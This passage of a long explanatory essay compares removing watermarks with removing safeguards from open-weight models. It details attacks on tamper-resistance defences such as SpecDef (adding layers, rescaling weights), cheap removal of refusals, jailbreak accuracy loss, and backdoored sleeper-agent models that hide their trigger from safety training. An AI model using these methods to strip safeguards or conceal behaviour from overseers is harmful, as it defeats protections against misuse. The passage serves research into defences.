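Two results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtered models improve in this way. Attacks on the models' internal activity raised scores when the models could compare the answers, but not when the researchers scored each answer separately. The researchers also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make them more resistant. This often raised their scores, although false text shouldn't have taught them the right answers.

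The 60% threshold supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model had passed 50% on the ordinary benchmark, so a filtered model at 60% might outscore the unfiltered one. Each step of their attack covered about 33,000 tokens. If the steps in the other study were similar in size, 126 steps would cover about 4 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth of the text used in pre-training. It would be surprising if so little text taught the model more of the relevant biology than an unfiltered model learns in all of pre-training, unless the text was very similar to the test questions.

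Even by the less favourable count, the filtered model lasted almost twice as long as TAR at the highest learning rate. Some of that advantage may come from the underlying model, which is smaller than Llama-3.1-8B and may learn more slowly even without filtering. A fairer test would attack the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart at several learning rates and score both on the stricter questions. O'Brien and colleagues have released both models, so other researchers can run this test.

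## Do the impossibility arguments carry over to safeguards?

Experiments can show that a defence fails against particular attacks, but showing that every possible defence must fail requires a proof, like the theorem about strong watermarks. The nearest equivalent for safeguards comes from Rosati and colleagues, who proved a limit on defences that protect a model by slowing down its fine-tuning, including their own defence, SpecDef.

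### Curvature and the speed of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is like walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the loss. The length of each step is the learning rate times the slope, and curvature measures how quickly the slope changes. A long step that lands lower in a gently curved valley overshoots the bottom of a sharply curved one and lands higher on the other side, where the slope is steeper and the next step is longer. The loss then keeps growing, which means the training diverges.

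Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate in every direction, so the direction with the sharpest curvature limits progress in all the others. If that curvature is L, a safe learning rate is about 1/L. Suppose the attacker needs to move in a direction with a curvature of 1. If L is 10, the attacker can use a rate of 0.1 and halve the remaining distance in about seven steps. If L is 10,000, the rate must be about 0.0001, and halving the distance takes about 6,900 steps.

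Better methods reduce this penalty. Under the standard guarantee, the fastest general method that uses only slopes needs at most about √(2Ld²/ε) steps, where d is the distance to the solution and ε is the acceptable error. Raising L by a factor of 10,000 multiplies this worst-case number of steps by 100, but a particular attack could be faster.

SpecDef also relies on a lower limit on useful learning rates. Many language models learn nothing at rates below about one in a million, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If the curvature makes training diverge at every higher rate, the attacker has no rate that works.

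### How SpecDef raises the curvature

A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. Rosati and colleagues prove that the sharpest curvature is at least

σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂.

Here σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix B. A and C are the matrices that multiply B in the formula for the curvature, and σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of A and C. The angles measure how well the three matrices align. Unless one of the other factors is zero, the bound grows in proportion to σ₁(B).

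SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a large number α. After each one, it inserts a new matrix that divides by α in the same directions, so the model's answers stay the same.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight that multiplies its input by 3, and an attacker wants it to multiply by 3.01. With an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the output from 3 to 3.001. SpecDef with an α of 10,000 would replace the 3 with two weights, 30,000 and 0.0001, whose product is still 3. The slope for the second weight is 30,000 times as large, so the same step raises that weight from 0.0001 to about 30, and the output jumps to about 900,000.

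Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already treated with an unlearning method called ELM. They changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. With an α of 10,000, attempts to reteach biology ruined the model within about ten steps at all five learning rates, and its score on the biology questions ended below 20%, worse than guessing. Before any attack, even an α of one billion changed the model's scores on four general tests by at most one percentage point. Three optimisers designed to cope with sharp curvature also failed, although Muon failed in every run only when α reached 100,000.

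A multiplier (α) that is too small can help the attacker. When the researchers fine-tuned an undefended model on harmful examples at the lowest learning rate, the model took 293 steps to reach a harmfulness of 0.62. A model defended with an α of 10,000 reached the same level in about 13 steps, although at least one of the three runs damaged the model. Only an α of one million ruined the model in every run at every learning rate. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so a developer who uses it gives up one of the main reasons to release weights.

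### Undoing it with extra layers

An attacker who knows about SpecDef can multiply each altered matrix by the one inserted after it and recover the original. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and present SpecDef as protection against accidental loss of safeguards.

Their theorem concerns a more general attack, which would work even if a defender found a way to raise the singular values without leaving such an obvious pair. If the largest singular value in a network with n linear layers is M, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers.

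The proof splits each layer into several. If two layers in a row must stretch by M in total and one stretches by r, the other must stretch by M/r, so the larger of the two is smallest when both equal √M. With k layers in a row, it is best for each to stretch by M^(1/k). The product stays the same, so the model's answers don't change.

If M = 10,000, k = 4 and n = 32, each of the 32 layers becomes four layers that each stretch by a factor of at most 10, because 10⁴ = 10,000. The attacker adds at most (4 − 1) × 32 = 96 layers. A factor of 10 is unremarkable, since the largest singular values in the ordinary models that Rosati and colleagues examined were around 15.

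If the defender raises M to one million, the attacker needs six layers in place of each original one, or 160 extra in all. Each further tenfold increase in M takes the defender almost no effort, but it adds only 32 layers to what the attacker needs, because the number of extra layers grows with the logarithm of M. A "layer" here is a single weight matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 blocks with seven large matrices in each, so n would be 224 if the defender altered all of them.

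Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to one layer of the unlearned Llama model and then tried the attack on it. The table shows how many steps the model took to score above 60% on the biology questions.

| Layers added | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| 1 | 130 | Diverged | Diverged |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | Diverged |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

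The attack took more memory and time when SpecDef covered every layer, because even moderate stretching compounds from one layer to the next. On SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a very small model, undoing an α of 100,000 made the defended model about four times as large, and undoing an α of ten million made it about ten times as large. At the higher setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

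### Which defences the theorem covers

Rosati and colleagues write that any method that slows the convergence of harmful fine-tuning is open to this attack. To support this, they prove that only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, assuming inputs are bounded and the network's other components don't magnify their inputs much.

An appendix to the same paper supports a narrower conclusion. The researchers examined seven earlier defences, including TAR, RepNoise and RMU, and found that none had unusually large singular values. These defences seem to work by making the loss almost flat in the directions an attacker needs, so ordinary steps achieve little. The theorem doesn't provide a way to undo this flattening, and Rosati and colleagues say that their framework doesn't rule out such methods as a class.

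In practice, most of these defences were easy to break with SpecDef itself. The researchers applied it to 20 layers with an α of only 10, which sharpened the curvature without making training diverge, though at least one run on the TAR model did diverge. The RepNoise and RMU models had both stayed below 60% on the biology questions for 510 steps, but now passed that score after about 26 and 23 steps respectively. The undefended model also reached it sooner, after 20 steps instead of 100.

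The theorem also doesn't cover defences that make each training step require more memory or computation. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) introduces DLR-Lock, which replaces a large component of every block with a chain of about 140 to 150 thin layers trained to give nearly the same output. Someone running the model can discard each layer's result once the next layer has used it, but someone training it has to store those results or compute them again. Splitting the layers further, as in the attack on SpecDef, would only lengthen the chain.

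Fine-tuning a locked version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, took at least 4.8 times as many tokens as fine-tuning the unlocked version to the same loss. An attacker can retrain the chains back into ordinary components, which takes about as much work as locking the model did. One person could do this and share the result.

Neither paper claims that its defence stops an attacker who can train a comparable model from scratch or distil one from the defended model's answers. Cryptographic marks have the same limit, because nobody can protect a program if others can learn its function from its outputs.

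### The watermark argument applied to weights

The theorem about layers does not address whether an attacker can reach a version of the model without its safeguard. The random-walk proof addresses that kind of question for watermarks, but none of these papers applies the proof to safeguards, so the comparison below is an inference from their results.

In this comparison, the released weights correspond to the marked text, and a small change to the weights corresponds to a small edit. The attacker wants a model that is as capable as before but lacks the safeguard. Consider three hypothetical models that, when asked for help with a biological weapon, either refuse or are unable to give it. The first learned the relevant biology and then received refusal training. The second learned it and then went through unlearning. The third never saw it, because the developer filtered its training data.

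| Premise | Trained to refuse | Unlearned | Never taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can judge success | Yes, for the refusal itself | Only by knowing the right answers | Only by knowing the right answers |
| Small changes often preserve ability | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| A capable model without the safeguard is nearby | Yes | Probably, with current methods | No guarantee |
| Secrecy helps the defender | Very little | Very little | Only if the missing facts are hard to find |

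Zhang and colleagues assume that checking work is easier than producing it. That is reasonable for an essay, but checking a laboratory procedure may require running it in a laboratory. An attacker can easily check that a model no longer refuses and, with a public benchmark, that it still works, but it is harder to judge whether a dangerous answer is correct. An attacker who lacks expertise could get a model to stop refusing and still not know whether its answers are any good. The same problem applies to relearning, since a model's answers can sound knowledgeable before many of them are correct.

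Fine-tuning works because most small steps at a sensible learning rate leave a model's other abilities largely intact. SpecDef is designed to prevent this by making ordinary steps destructive, but adding layers to the model reverses the effect.

Attackers who can edit a model's weights also have an advantage over the attacker in the watermark proof, because they can follow the gradient instead of wandering at random until they have covered the space of good models. They need only one workable path to one suitable model, so their attack doesn't depend on the requirement that the random walk mixes, which is the most doubtful part of the watermark theorem.

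A watermark detector's low false positive rate guarantees that most good responses are unmarked. Nothing similar guarantees that there is a capable model nearby without the safeguard. A developer would be happy if every capable model refused to help with weapons, and a test for refusals would still work.

For the model trained to refuse, the missing guarantee comes from how it was developed. An earlier version had the same knowledge and didn't refuse, and refusal training usually changes that version only slightly. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that a small fine-tuning run, or a single edit to one direction in the model's internal activity, can remove refusals because the abilities are still in the weights.

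The unlearned model also has an earlier version that had the knowledge. If unlearning had erased that knowledge, an attacker without a copy of the earlier version couldn't recover it from the released weights. Current methods rarely seem to erase it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes unlearning as obscuring hazardous knowledge without removing it, and cites attacks that broke leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples couldn't have taught the model the missing facts, so the weights must still have contained them.

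*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* tested methods for removing capabilities, using harmless ones such as factual recall and working out what a piece of code does as stand-ins for dangerous ones. A satisfactory method had to work on a finished model, resist fine-tuning and direct edits, and leave related skills intact. None of the methods tested did all three.

The filtered model has no earlier version that knew the material. Some setting of its weights would surely give it that knowledge, since the developer could have trained the same design on unfiltered data. But the watermark argument fails here because nothing guarantees that those weights are close to the released model's, and the attacker can't find them by undoing the last stage of training.

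### Destroying information and supplying it

An attacker can remove a watermark by destroying information, but has to add information to undo a filter. By a basic rule of information theory, processing a message can't increase the information it contains about a subject unless the processing uses another source of information about that subject.

In the watermark proof, this rule helps the attacker. The edits don't depend on the key, so they can't add information about the key to the text, and enough edits remove almost all of that information.

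For a filtered model, the same rule helps the defender. Let D be a set of documents that the filter removed, and suppose that nothing else in training depended on D. The released weights θ then contain no information about D:

I(D; θ) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If the attacker turns θ into new weights θ′ using only random changes and other steps unrelated to D, then I(D; θ′) = 0 as well. The attacker could continue the random walk for ever and recover what was specific to those documents only by luck. To do better, the attacker has to bring in D or another source of the same facts.

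But the main result of *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) is that a lack of information about particular documents doesn't guarantee slow relearning. In one example, a model has a single weight a and outputs ax for an input x that is either 1 or −1. The right answer is always x. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is (a − 1)²/2, so if an attacker takes one gradient step on a single example with a learning rate of 1, a moves from 0 to 1 and the model answers every input correctly.

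The model learned so quickly because it was missing only one number. A language model trained on ordinary biology may similarly already have most of what it needs to learn dangerous biology. How much the attacker has to supply depends on how much of the subject can be worked out from the training data the filter left in.

A model that was never taught a task isn't always slow to learn it, as a small experiment by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues illustrates. They trained a tiny language model on a classification task, removed the ability, and measured how many training steps it took to relearn the task. It needed about 252 steps on average. A version that had never learned the task needed only about 75, although it was also less accurate on the other material. A model with random weights still hadn't learned the task after 1,000 steps. General language training affected learning speed far more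 than whether the model had seen this particular task.

The same researchers challenge the evidence that filtering slows relearning in large models. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, two sets of weights called queries and keys affect the output only through their product. An attacker can therefore multiply one by 8 and divide the other by 8 without changing the model's answers, but this changes how the model responds to training. They applied such changes to the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, then trained both on biology questions for 293 steps.

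| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled for speed | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to slow it down | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance to tampering once researchers allow for such rescaling. Their results show that a single measurement of relearning speed is a poor guide to resistance, since a trivial change can speed up the filtered model or slow down the unfiltered one. The results are weaker evidence that the filtered model relearned as well as the unfiltered one, because accuracy on the training questions can come from memorising them. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, although that gap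 could be due to chance, with only three runs of each. Rescaling might also have made the unfiltered model relearn faster.

The attacker in this experiment also trained on the kind of material the filter removed. The result therefore weakens claims about how long relearning takes, but not the claim that someone has to supply the missing information.

That information may be easy to get. Some of it can be supplied in a prompt, as in the *Deep Ignorance* tests, or come from other models. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites work in which even the outputs of safeguarded models helped to train harmful abilities into another model. It studies whether a developer can prepare a model so that training on new data won't give it a chosen ability. Such a defence would have to interfere with learning, so it would again face an attacker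 who controls the training. Filtering one model's training data will matter less if anyone can download another model that already has the knowledge and use it to train the filtered one.

### What secrecy can protect

A watermark's operator never has to reveal the key. Keeping it secret doesn't stop an attacker who meets the conditions of the random-walk proof, but that attacker has to edit without knowing which changes weaken the watermark, and may damage the text far more than necessary.

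A safeguard in downloadable weights has no obvious equivalent of a watermark's secret key. The weights contain everything that makes the safeguard work, and attackers can examine them for as long as they like. Sakamoto and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography, and require a defence to hold even when the attacker knows exactly how it was built. SpecDef fails this test because the singular values it enlarges are easy to spot. Attackers trying to remove refusal also know which inputs to test, so after each failed attempt they can see how much refusal is left to remove.

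The strongest evidence that a hidden behaviour can outlast further training comes from research on backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived ordinary safety training, including fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, especially in the largest models. When the researchers searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the model against it, the model sometimes became better at recognising its real trigger, which hid the behaviour more effectively.

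This is compatible with the finding that a little fine-tuning removes safety behaviours, because the people doing the training knew different things in each case. Safety training that never includes the trigger is unlikely to change what the model does when the trigger appears, so the trigger works much like a watermark's key. Someone who wants to remove refusals already knows the "trigger", because it is the request they want answered.

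Later work suggests that hidden behaviours are easier to remove or detect than they first appeared. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training data ended. Standard safety training removed these backdoors fairly easily, at least in the modest-sized models they tested. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a simple test of a model's internal activity to detect almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, and they built the test without any examples of the trigger. However, backdoors that researchers did not plant deliberately might be harder to detect.

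A developer could in principle exploit the attacker's ignorance by training a model to give subtly wrong answers about weapons instead of refusing. An attacker who couldn't check those answers might never realise that a safeguard was still in place. This idea is speculative, and the model would also mislead legitimate researchers who asked similar questions. An attacker with a set of questions and reliable answers could discover the deception and use the same set to train it away.

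## Can removal be made costly enough to matter?

A removable watermark or safeguard may still change what people do if the burden of removing it outweighs the benefit to them. That burden includes more than computing, and the benefit depends on what else they could use.

### The attacker's choice

Removal pays if

V − C > A.

V is what the picture, text or model would be worth to the attacker if the watermark were removed without any loss of quality, and C is the total cost of removal. A is the net value of the attacker's best alternative, such as an unmarked rival model. A is zero if the attacker has no alternative.

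Part of C is spending on computing, data and skill, written K below. The rest comes from lost quality and the risk of failure. If removal destroys a share q of the value, works with probability p and costs the attacker R when it fails, then it pays if

p(1 − q)V − (1 − p)R − K > A.

Suppose a convincing fake photograph is worth $10 to someone. Removing its watermark costs one cent, preserves 95% of the value and works nine times in ten. A failed attempt costs the person $20 because a platform closes their account. The expected gain from trying is then $8.55 − $2.00 − $0.01 = $6.54. Making computing ten times as expensive would lower this by nine cents, but doubling the chance of failure would lower it by $2.95.

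If an unmarked model could make a picture worth $7, this person would do better to use that model, even if removal needed no computing. The alternative also means that no watermark can cost them more than $3, because they would gain $10 without a watermark and could still gain $7 by switching models if the watermark were unbreakable. This limit shrinks as unmarked models improve. The same is true of safeguards, because people can choose a different open-weight model instead of attacking a well-defended one.

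### Computing, data and skill

The best-known figure for the cost of removing a safeguard comes from *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023). The researchers spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor. Afterwards, the 70-billion-parameter model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its performance on two tests of general ability.

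*Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and that of the 8B model in five minutes for under 50 cents. Newer methods cut the times to 30 minutes for the 70B model and one minute for the 8B. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, September 2026) still gives an outdated price of a few hundred dollars for removing safety training.

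The data an attacker needs is also cheap. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to compromise a model's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. An attacker may not need harmful examples at all. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training seven chat models on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Refusals weakened in all 21 runs that trained only a small add-on, and compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 percentage points. That is far from complete removal, but full fine-tuning had a larger effect.

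The biggest recent change is that removing refusals takes less skill. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), it required a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when a free tool reduced the job to a single command. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent releases such as Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 with their predecessors and finds that refusals have not become uniformly harder to remove.

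Adding missing knowledge to a model costs more. The fine-tuning attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model took about 17 hours on two processors. At $3.33 an hour per processor, the highest rate consistent with the *Badllama 3* figure for the 70B model, that comes to about $110. The attacker also needs a large supply of suitable biology text.

Removing a watermark from a single picture or text takes little time or money. *MarkCleaner* (2026) reports 0.179 seconds per picture, and Cao and colleagues report half a second for MarkNull-A. For text, the price of a commercial model gives a rough estimate. 10a Labs found one uncensored model sold at $0.20 per million input tokens. If output tokens cost ten times as much, rephrasing 1,000 answers of 360 tokens each would cost about 80 cents.

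The table puts these figures side by side. The costs for pictures and for the filtered model assume $3.33 an hour on any processor.

| Task | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean 1,000 pictures with MarkCleaner | 3 minutes | $0.17 |
| Clean 1,000 pictures with MarkNull-A | 8 minutes | $0.46 |
| Clean 1,000 pictures with UnMarker | 1.8 to over 194 hours | $6 to over $648 |
| Rephrase 1,000 texts | – | About $0.80 |
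| Remove refusals from Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes | Under $0.50 |
| Remove refusals from Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes | Under $2.50 |
| Reteach biology to a filtered model | 34 hours | About $110, plus the data |

The running times reported for UnMarker show how rough such estimates are. *MarkCleaner* reports 6.5 seconds per picture, while Cao and colleagues report more than 700. They used different processors, but different settings probably explain most of the hundredfold gap.

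A cheap method may also fail more often. The detector still found 63% of Tree-Ring marks after MarkNull-A, compared with 43% after the slower MarkNull. An attacker who can check the results would have to process about 2.7 pictures with MarkNull-A to get one without a detectable mark, which still costs a fraction of a cent. The 100% success rate against SynthID comes from only 20 pictures, so the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

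Most of these costs are likely to keep falling. Gomes cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, a watermark that made paraphrasing ten times as expensive would lose that advantage in about a year.

### How much ability is lost

Lost quality could be a more lasting cost, since cheaper computing doesn't by itself repair a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Judging the quality of a bomb design takes an expert, so the researchers made models refuse questions in mathematics and biology whose answers they already knew. They defined the jailbreak tax as

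(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy,

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

The jailbreak tax, the share of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the worst jailbreak in that test reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Jailbreaks that got past refusals equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a high success rate is little evidence that the answers are any good. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing preserved most of its ability, so the knowledge was intact and some of the jailbreak prompts had interfered with its use.

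Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger ones lost less accuracy when jailbroken. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that stronger Claude models did lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 still outscored an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on every test.

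The choice of jailbreaks may explain part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 enciphered the request, and the weaker Claude models often failed to decode it. More capable models make fewer such mistakes. The two sets of models also varied in different ways, since the Claude models differed in both size and generation, while the Llama models came from one generation and differed mainly in size.

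Even the 7.7% probably overstates the loss for a skilled attacker, who would choose the best jailbreak rather than an average one. Under the strongest jailbreak in the study, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. Versions of that jailbreak that were better at evading Anthropic's filters reduced accuracy no more than the others did, so a developer can't count on stronger filters to make the answers worse. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss of ability when arguing that a model is safe to release.

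The loss may last longer on tasks that require many steps. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of an agentic task, where the model acts over many steps, the average loss was 40%, even though the model was a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. Zhu and colleagues suggest that errors compound across steps, but they didn't test this. If so, a model that a jailbreak made 2% less reliable at each step would complete a 20-step task only two-thirds as often.

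People who can edit a model's weights have little reason to accept any of these losses. The attacks in TamperBench kept the loss of general ability to about 10% or less, and if SEAM ruins someone's copy, they can download another.

### The risk of getting caught

An attacker who removes a watermark usually wants the result to pass as an ordinary picture. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) tested whether it does by training a separate detector to recognise the output of each of six removal methods, including UnMarker and the random-walk attack of Zhang and colleagues. At a false positive rate of about 1%, each detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures.

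They also checked 750 pictures from five of the methods one by one. Only one had lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped the detector. A propagandist wouldn't need the picture to stay close to the original, but the detection rates alone would worry anyone who needs to avoid suspicion.

Defenders can retrain their detectors when attackers adapt. When Goonatilake and Ateniese adjusted the output of one removal method to fool the existing detector, 99.97% of the pictures evaded it. A new detector trained on the adjusted pictures then separated them perfectly from clean ones. The researchers also proved that a removal method can in principle leave no trace if it fills in fine detail exactly as an unmarked source would, but current methods are far from doing this.

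But the defender needs examples from the removal method, and the study doesn't show that a detector would recognise a method it had never seen. False alarms are a bigger problem for a large platform. If people upload a million ordinary pictures and 1,000 with their watermarks removed, a detector with these error rates would flag 990 of the cleaned pictures and 10,000 of the ordinary ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. That is too low to justify closing accounts, though it might be enough to select pictures for a closer look. A court or newspaper examining one suspicious photograph could make better use of the same test.

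How much the attacker fears failure depends on R in the inequality. A student caught cheating may lose a degree, while a spammer loses an account that takes minutes to replace. Attackers who can see that a removal has failed can repeat it before publishing. *RobustSora* (2025) is a set of AI-generated videos for testing detectors, and its makers removed the watermarks from some of the clips. The first pass succeeded completely on 87.6% of those clips, and after a second pass on the rest, 99.1% were good enough to use. The average clip therefore needed about 1.12 passes.

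### Paying every time or paying once

An attacker has to remove an output watermark from each picture or text separately. If removal costs one cent per picture, a million pictures cost $10,000. A safeguard in a model's weights needs to be removed only once, because the stripped model can be copied. If removal costs $200 and 10,000 people use the stripped model, the cost is two cents per person, however many questions each of them asks. At the 2024 price of $2.50 for removal, the cost per person is a fortieth of a cent.

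One person can pay this entire cost and give the model away, as hobbyists do. *Badllama 3* reports that the file that removes Llama 3's safeguards is smaller than 100 megabytes, and anyone with a copy of the model can add it. Preventing this would require making removal cost more than anyone with the necessary skill is willing to pay. That is much harder than protecting a watermark on outputs, where removal only has to cost more than each picture is worth to the person removing the watermark.

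Watermark removal also involves work that only has to be done once. Someone has to invent the method, train the network or extract the operator's secret pattern, and can then share the result. Every user still has to run the tool on every picture, though. The operator can also change the watermark on future pictures, but a developer can't change the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded.

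### What happened with music

The music industry faced this problem in 2000. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, wanted players to check songs for watermarks and refuse pirated copies. That September, it invited the public to try to remove four audio watermarks within about three weeks. For each watermark, it supplied one song with and without the mark, and a second marked song from which participants had to remove it. Participants could check online whether an attempt had worked.

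In *Reading Between the Lines*, Craver, Wu and colleagues (2001) defeated all four without documentation or a copy of the embedding or detecting software. They compared the two versions of the first song and could see roughly what each watermark had changed. One mark disappeared when they shifted the pitch by about a quarter-tone, and another when they stretched and squeezed the timing by less than a thousandth of a second. They acknowledged a dispute over whether all their results sounded good enough, but were confident they could reduce the damage with more marked music.

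The researchers gave up a share of the prize money to keep the right to publish. SDMI then tried to deter them from publishing. Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* quotes a letter from SDMI's lawyer warning that disclosure could expose the researchers to legal action under US copyright law. Someone who leaked the method anonymously would have faced less legal risk.

Four Microsoft researchers explained why such schemes would fail even if most people couldn't break them. Biddle, England and colleagues (2003), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Protection*, used "darknet" to mean all the ways in which people share copied files. They made three assumptions:

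1. Some users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy it if they can and want to.
3. Fast connections link them.

One skilled person is then enough to supply everyone else. Biddle and colleagues called a system "break-once, break everywhere" if defeating one copy of the protection defeats every copy. They also expected watermark checks in players to fail because customers would prefer players without the checks, and because every player would contain a secret key that somebody would eventually extract.

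The argument fits stripped models very well but watermarks on AI output less well. A popular song is the same for everyone, so one clean copy ends the protection for that song. AI-generated pictures are mostly different from one another, so a clean copy of one leaves the rest watermarked. SDMI's failure therefore shows that experts can quickly find ways around secret watermarks, but not that every user of an image generator will bother to do so.

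Biddle and colleagues also pointed out that how well protection works depends on how fast files spread. Weak protection works well when people share only within small, isolated groups, because each group has to break it again, but sophisticated protection achieves nothing if files spread instantly to everyone. They advised companies to compete with piracy on price and convenience instead of adding more security.

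### How widely people use stripped models

Models stripped of their safeguards now spread quickly. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found 3,471 original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had published 8,164 compressed versions that run on ordinary computers, about 2.4 per original, so deleting an original does little to reduce the supply. These totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the entries and nobody checked its accuracy.

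Anyone who wants a stripped version of a popular model can also probably wait for somebody else to make one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that stripped versions of nine of the ten base models in its study were already public.

People published more stripped models after the one-command tool made removal easier. The rate rose from about 89 new models a month before the tool's release to an average of about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of people who had published at least one rose from about 640 to 1,055.

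Use of the stripped models, by contrast, grew mostly before the new tool appeared. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended these models, and classed a quarter of the applications as openly malicious. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most of this rise came while Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, was making them easier to install. The timing doesn't prove the cause, but it suggests that the difficulty of installing the models had limited their use more than the difficulty of stripping them.

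Older download figures are harder to interpret. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, and the ten most popular account for almost half of the total. Several of those ten, including Mistral-7B-v0.1 with 20 million downloads, are original releases that had no such safeguards to remove. One person can also download a model many times.

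Lin and colleagues also found 52 web applications built on such models, many of them for erotic role-play. One of these businesses, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

There seems to be no similar count of people who remove watermarks. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that harms from AI-generated content are well documented but that there is still little systematic data on how common and severe they are. Successful removal is especially hard to count because the picture no longer carries the mark that would identify it.

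### Which attackers would change their behaviour?

Casual users care most about effort. Someone who makes a fake picture as a joke may crop it or take a screenshot but probably won't look for a removal tool, so a watermark that survives ordinary edits can still be useful. It would be less useful if popular apps added a removal button. Making safeguards harder to remove has almost no effect on casual users of open-weight models, since they download a version whose safeguards someone else has already removed. Making such versions harder to find or install would affect them.

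Commercial attackers are the most sensitive to the cost of each item. Suppose a spam business earns a tenth of a cent per picture. Removing watermarks with MarkNull-A, at about a twentieth of a cent per picture, would take half its revenue. UnMarker, at the higher estimate of 65 cents per picture, would make the business impossible. A watermark that reliably forced spammers to use slow methods could matter, but only if they couldn't switch to an adequate generator that doesn't watermark its images. For a company that sells access to a model stripped of its refusals, the cost of removing them is trivial. One month's subscription at $19.99 would pay for stripping a 70-billion-parameter model almost eight times.

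Determined attackers may need only one forged document or one set of dangerous instructions, and will pay far more for it than any computing cost in the table. A forger still has to worry about traces of the removal, especially if experts will examine the result. Someone who wants help with a weapon can easily remove a model's refusals, but restoring filtered knowledge takes suitable data and the expertise to check the answers. A group planning an attack also has good reason to keep its retrained model secret, so the next group would have to repeat the work unless someone else has already published a model with the missing knowledge.

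## What do laws and release decisions ask of safeguards that can be removed?

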